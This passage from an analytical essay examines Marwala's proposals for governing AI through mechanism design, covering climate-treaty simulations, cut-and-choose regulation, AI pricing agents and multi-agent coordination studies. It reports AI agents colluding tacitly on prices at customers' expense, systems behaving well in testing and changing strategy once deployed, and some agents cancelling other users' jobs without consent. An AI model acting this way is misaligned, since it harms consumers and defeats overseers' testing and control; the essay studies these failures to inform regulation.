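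Koster and colleagues turned this behaviour into a simple rule: share roughly in proportion to past returns until the pool is nearly full, then share equally. It did about as well as the AI. A retrained AI later produced higher but less equal earnings, and players still preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. This may be the most useful result for treaties, since a parliament is unlikely to ratify a rule that nobody can explain. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) also converts an AI's policy into readable rules, but tests it only in simulation.

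Both experiments gave the AI a power that treaty bodies lack. The workers in the tax game could not refuse to pay, and the manager controlled the pool. A climate fund could withhold money from countries that want it, but this gives it no power over the countries that pay in.

### Simulated climate treaties

Climate simulations come closer to Marwala's subject. In *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2022) introduced RICE-N, a model of the world economy and climate in which each region is a program that learns to pursue its own interests. They stress that no central authority can enforce climate agreements. Yet the basic version of their model prevents regions from breaking their promises, which they admit is "less realistic".

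A later paper on the model, by Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025), found that both two-party deals and a "climate club" substantially reduced warming for a small loss of output. In the club, as described in *AI4GCC* (2023), regions propose targets for cutting emissions every five years, and each must meet the highest target it accepts. Members then put tariffs on goods from regions that do less. The tariffs are a realistic way to punish outsiders, but the software still forces members to meet their targets. In separate simulations, *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) found that competing agents rarely reached a good climate outcome.

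In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) let simulated countries break their promises and varied the penalty for doing so. Each year from 2016 to 2085, four identical countries offered one another deals on methane, accepted or rejected them, and then decided what to do. The ranges below cover three training runs at each penalty.

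| Penalty | Combined result (closer to zero is better) | Peak warming | Highest average commitment (1 = full effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | 1.54 to 1.56°C | Not reported |
| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | 1.47 to 1.48°C | 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | 1.47°C | 0.83 |
| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | 1.47 to 1.48°C | 0.32 |

Without penalties, the countries did worse than under a fixed policy of equal effort, which scored −87.1. With a low penalty, they broke between 5 and 15 of 69 commitments, and with a medium one they broke none. A high penalty made them avoid ambitious promises. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that harsh enforcement can discourage participation. That is plausible, but three runs are too few to settle it. Peak warming barely changed, and the best run with a high penalty matched some with a low one.

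These countries also had the same costs and could see one another's emissions, so they had no private information. The software collected every penalty. The experiment can help a designer decide how large a penalty should be, but only if someone can impose it. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, not a prediction about real countries.

### "I cut, you choose"

Marwala's own recent proposal is much simpler. *Cutting the Cake of AI Governance*, a United Nations University article from March 2026, applies an old rule for sharing a cake, in which one person cuts it and the other chooses a piece. A cutter who makes one piece bigger can expect to be left with the smaller one, and so has a reason to cut evenly.

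Marwala wants AI developers to be the cutters. They would disclose their systems' training data, biases and risks, and propose tests. Regulators would then choose the strictest or most revealing one. He argues that this would make developers honest from the start and let regulators rely less on constant monitoring.

The cake rule works when the chooser can judge the pieces and the cutter must take whatever is left. Seabed mining under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea comes close to meeting both conditions. An applicant divides a proposed site into two parts of equal estimated value and gives the International Seabed Authority its data on both. The Authority reserves one part, and the applicant gets the other. An applicant that makes one part much richer risks losing it.

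AI regulation does not meet either condition. Marwala's own premise is that developers know more about their systems than regulators do, so the regulator cannot see the whole cake. The developer also does not have to live with the tests that the regulator rejects. A developer that knows of a dangerous flaw can propose three tests that all miss it, and the flaw will go undetected whichever test the regulator chooses.

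The proposal is stronger if regulators can add their own tests, as Marwala allows, and punish developers for hiding risks. But then inspections and penalties, rather than the cake rule, keep developers honest, and the regulator needs the expertise that the rule was supposed to make less necessary. Marwala accepts that no single rule is enough and notes that companies may move to countries with weaker oversight. A developer that can leave is in the same position as State C, which would rather stay out than take part honestly and lose 25.

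## What changes when AI takes part in political decisions?

Marwala's politics book has a chapter each on data, deep learning, language processing and social media. The publisher's summary does not give their arguments, but Marwala has written about similar topics in opinion articles. In those articles, AI is mostly an adviser. Someone gives it data, it returns an answer, and a person decides what to do.

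In *South Africa needs laws to deal with deepfakes, writes UJ’s Prof Marwala*, Marwala suggested that South Africa should perhaps think seriously about replacing its lawyers, judges and heads of constitutional watchdogs with AI, because machines were proving more rational than people. He acknowledged that machines can be biased, citing US government tests in which two facial-recognition algorithms from the company Idemia were more likely to confuse black faces than white ones. But he argued that representative data corrects a machine's bias, whereas people need more than education to stop discriminating.

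That may work for faces, because a developer can add photographs of the people the system misidentifies and check its answers against their real identities. Sentencing is harder because there is no record of the right sentences to check against. And if past judges gave one group longer sentences for the same offence, even a perfectly representative set of court records will contain that bias, and a machine that learns from the records will repeat it.

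Social media analysis leaves political decisions to people. For example, *Sentiment analysis using unsupervised learning for local government elections in South Africa*, a University of Pretoria study from outside Marwala's work, scores tweets from the 2021 campaign by how positive or negative they are. One of its programs is a neural network already trained on tweets, and two others use lists of words with known emotional weight. Parties can use the scores to adjust their campaigns to what voters seem to want.

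The system's weak point is its input, because people who tweet are not a fair sample of voters and can post false opinions without penalty. A party that knows its rival follows the scores can flood the platform with fake complaints to steer the rival's campaign. In mechanism design terms, the system relies on self-reporting but is not incentive compatible.

In the same article, Marwala also gave an early warning that deepfakes, media fabricated with deep neural networks, could disrupt elections. In *AI and emerging technologies are powerful tools*, Marwala and Ndzendze argued that new technologies had at least contributed to the decline of democracy, even if they had not directly caused it.

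The international relations book applies AI to abuses by governments. According to the abstract of its chapter *Human rights*, AI can identify patterns of abuse, predict conflict zones and improve the response. Marwala also expects the combination of AI, behavioural science and mechanism design to create new global problems while addressing old ones.

One such problem is that reports of abuse come from victims, journalists and monitors, and are scarcest where a government silences them. A program trained on those reports could rate a closed dictatorship as safer than a democracy with an active press. Another is that a tool for finding threatened witnesses would also help the people threatening them. An investigator can reasonably treat an alert as a reason to look more closely, but sanctions based on the alert alone would have the same problem with false alarms as conflict prediction.

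### Accuracy and truth

Marwala's recent statements are more guarded. In a 2025 lecture in Macau, summarized in United Nations University's *UNU Rector AI Lecture Series II*, he challenged the assumption that high accuracy amounts to truth. Whitehead's *'Accuracy Is Not Truth'* (2026) reports a similar warning against relying on probabilistic AI, from a University of Johannesburg conference in July. Later that month, in the United Nations podcast interview *Use AI responsibly for a better world*, Marwala said that he would not trust AI and advised users to "always doubt it, always verify what it tells you".

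A decision often depends on a single answer, and an AI system's overall accuracy does not show whether that answer is right. If a system summarizes 100 reports of abuse and gets 95 right, a minister who reads only one summary cannot tell whether it is one of the five bad ones.

Marwala's warning is more useful when people have something to check the AI's output against. They can compare a summary with its source document, but they can only check a forecast of war by waiting, and they have nothing to check a prison sentence against. The warning therefore supports using AI to summarize and search, but it is hard to reconcile with AI judges, whose job would be to give the final answer.

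### When AI agents play the game

In his August 2026 essay for United Nations University, Marwala shifts from discussing AI as an adviser to discussing it as a player. He argues that institutions used to write the rules of markets and people followed them, but AI now does some of both. AI agents work around the clock, learn quickly and explore every incentive in a system, so they find strategies that its designers did not foresee.

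Marwala gives the example of pricing algorithms that have learned to hold prices steady instead of competing, without any agreement between the firms that use them. He also points to trading algorithms trained on similar data, which react identically when markets are under stress and so remove some of the variety that normally keeps markets stable. In both cases the harm comes from many systems adapting to the same incentives, even though no single algorithm has failed.

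Marwala concludes that AI weakens the guarantee of honest behaviour that incentive compatibility is meant to provide. He argues that a system may behave well in testing and change its strategy once in use, so what was proven about it earlier might no longer hold.

Marwala contrasts kidney exchanges with high-frequency trading to show what is at stake. A kidney exchange swaps donors among patients whose own willing donors are incompatible with them. He writes that its algorithms work within rules that put fairness, transparency and accountability first. High-frequency markets, where programs trade in fractions of a second, change faster than regulators can follow. Responsibility is spread so thinly that nobody answers for the harm, which he calls "automated deniability".

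The contrast is fair, but good governance explains only part of it. In a kidney exchange, a central operator runs the matching, and doctors can test blood and tissue types instead of relying on a hospital's word. Traders run their own competing software and have strong reasons to hide their plans. Relations between states move more slowly than trading but are otherwise more like it than like a kidney exchange, because they have no central operator and much of the important information is secret.

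### What a proof of honesty covers

Marwala's remark about yesterday's proof needs correction. A valid proof remains valid, and its conclusion applies to machines as much as to people, but only when its assumptions hold.

In an invented auction, not one of Marwala's examples, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. One bidder values the object at 100 and the other at 90. If both bid these amounts, the first wins, pays 90 and gains 10. Bidding more than your value can change the result only by making you overpay, and bidding less can change it only by losing you a worthwhile purchase. Bidding your true value is therefore the best policy whatever the other bidder does, and this holds whether or not the bidders are human.

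If the second bidder instead agrees to bid zero, the first still bids 100, wins and pays nothing. The seller loses 90, which the bidders can share. The second bidder has no reason to break the agreement, because winning would mean paying 100 for something worth 90. Two bidders can therefore gain by lying together, even though the proof is correct that no bidder can gain by lying alone.

If the same bidders meet repeatedly, they do not need to share the money, because they can take turns bidding zero. When it is the second bidder's turn to win, the first could cheat, buy the object for 90 and gain 10, but both would then go back to honest bidding. The first bidder does better by waiting for its next turn, when it gets an object worth 100 for free, as long as it values a gain in the next auction at least one-ninth as much as the same gain in this one. AI agents suit such arrangements because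 they can meet thousands of times and keep a record of every bid.

Marwala's concern about adaptation is also justified because proving that a strategy is best does not show that a learning program will find it. A poorly trained agent may bid too much or too little even when an honest bid would get it a better result.

### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

The evidence on collusion comes mainly from simulated markets. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that earlier studies used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action earns the highest reward. Those programs often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models can start from written instructions, so they are more plausible sellers in real markets.

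In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models acting as sellers still collude when they differ from one another. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and set prices over repeated rounds. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit, but not the formula that linked price to sales. The researchers told some agents to maximize profit over a long period and others to consider only the short term. They also varied how much of their rivals' past prices the agents could see.

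| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data, one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
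| Five patient agents | 3% |

The patient pairs explained their prices as a way to avoid a destructive price war. The same logic sustained restraint in the repeated arms race. Marwala is right that the behaviour can arise without an agreement, but differences in patience, data or type of algorithm weakened it, and it nearly disappeared with five sellers.

Some kinds of variety don't help, though. When a larger model faced a smaller one, the larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. A third seller made collusion slower to develop but raised prices further. Keppo and colleagues also cite a study of real markets, which found that algorithmic pricing raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted it.

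These results complicate Marwala's call for transparency. Publishing every seller's prices would help customers and auditors, but also help the sellers' agents detect and punish a price cut. Giving the data only to a regulator would avoid that second effect.

The party that writes the rules may also benefit from them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research on markets where people delegate their shopping to AI agents. Without any explicit agreement, platforms and sellers each learned strategies that together exploited the agents' biases at consumers' expense.

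The same ability could be welcome in diplomacy. Two rival states that want to stop arming need agents that can sustain restraint without an enforcer, as the patient sellers did. Collusion and cooperation can work in the same way, but they differ in who is harmed. The sellers' restraint hurt their customers, and a quiet understanding between two powerful states could likewise hurt a third.

### One agent for each person

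AI agents can also fail without cheating. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent serving everybody with teams in which each person had their own agent. They tested up to five models on 77 scenarios across four settings. In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the others, programmers competed to have their code merged before a deadline, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups arranged a shared meal or trip.

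The table gives results for two Claude models from Anthropic when the separate agents could message one another. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the third shows how often the clinic saw an urgent patient in time and rebooked the patient who lost a slot.

| | One agent for everybody: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 | Separate agents: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
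| Computing budget | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Merging code | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

In the meal and travel setting, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams. The teams sharing a computing budget achieved 7% and 2% of the best possible result without messages.

The causes varied. As the budget teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more value overall, so judging a mechanism only by its total output would miss the problem. In the meal and travel setting, agents often confirmed an order before reading a message asking them to change it.

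To address that last problem, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a simple rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule. Because the rule changed only the platform, this result supports Marwala's argument that good behaviour has to be built into the rules as well as the model.

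Similar agents can also hinder one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared enough resources to complete eight jobs. With no extra information, groups using the model Sol completed an average of 6.00 jobs. Giving each agent in a group a different number raised this to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Gemini groups also did best with different numbers, but the model Haiku made the same choice in every condition. Different numbers probably help because they stop agents with identical information from all making the same choice, the problem Marwala describes in financial markets.

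These disputes were all relatively friendly. The users in *Worse Together* wanted different things, but compromises were available. The single agent also had access to every user's request, whereas rival governments would be less willing to share theirs with a common AI system.

### A stress test and a power to withdraw

Marwala's essay proposes continuous auditing, real-time monitoring and independent oversight. His firmest demand is that African policymakers let no automated market mechanism operate at national or continental scale without a stress test before deployment and a named regulator with the power to pull the system back.

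The experiments suggest that a serious stress test would need many agents from different developers, interacting for long enough for collusion to appear. Testing agents one at a time would miss collusion. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that even teams of AI agents with a common goal reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a related proposal to require certification for AI agents that make market decisions.

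Such tests are expensive. Running the 74 scenarios in the *Worse Together* benchmark once, with every arrangement of agents, takes about 370 hours and 5.4 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process). Twenty runs, the study's usual number, would take about ten months if done one after another. Doing them in parallel would be faster but cost just as much. A large technology company could afford this more easily than a small country's stock exchange, so regulators might have to share tests or make developers pay for them.

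Passing such a test would also be weak evidence. Marwala warns that a system can behave perfectly in testing and then change. Researchers could measure collusion in the pricing experiments because they had written the market's formula and knew the competitive price, whereas a regulator of a real market has to estimate that price.

A named regulator is a better answer to "automated deniability", because the public would at least know who had failed to act. But the power to withdraw a system is credible only if a replacement is available. Shutting down an electricity market's pricing system without a backup could do more harm than the collusion the shutdown was meant to stop, so this remedy also requires keeping an older system ready for use.

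It also fits some of Marwala's examples poorly. If collusion emerges from the interaction of several firms' agents, there may be no single faulty system to withdraw. The regulator would do better to change the conditions under which the agents interact, for instance by limiting the data they share. Keppo and colleagues point to the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which targeted information-sharing as a way for firms to coordinate. They also suggest that merger reviews consider whether a deal would give pricing systems the same objectives.

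A country can exclude a cross-border system from its own market, and that threat has some force if the market is large. Control across a continent is harder. Marwala says that the African Union's AI strategy is beginning to call for verifiable infrastructure, but a strategy does not by itself give anyone the power to shut down an exchange in a member state. Governments would have to grant that power by treaty, and those that profited most from the system would have the least reason to sign. Control would be weaker still over AI agents that negotiate for governments, since each government could withdraw only its own agents.
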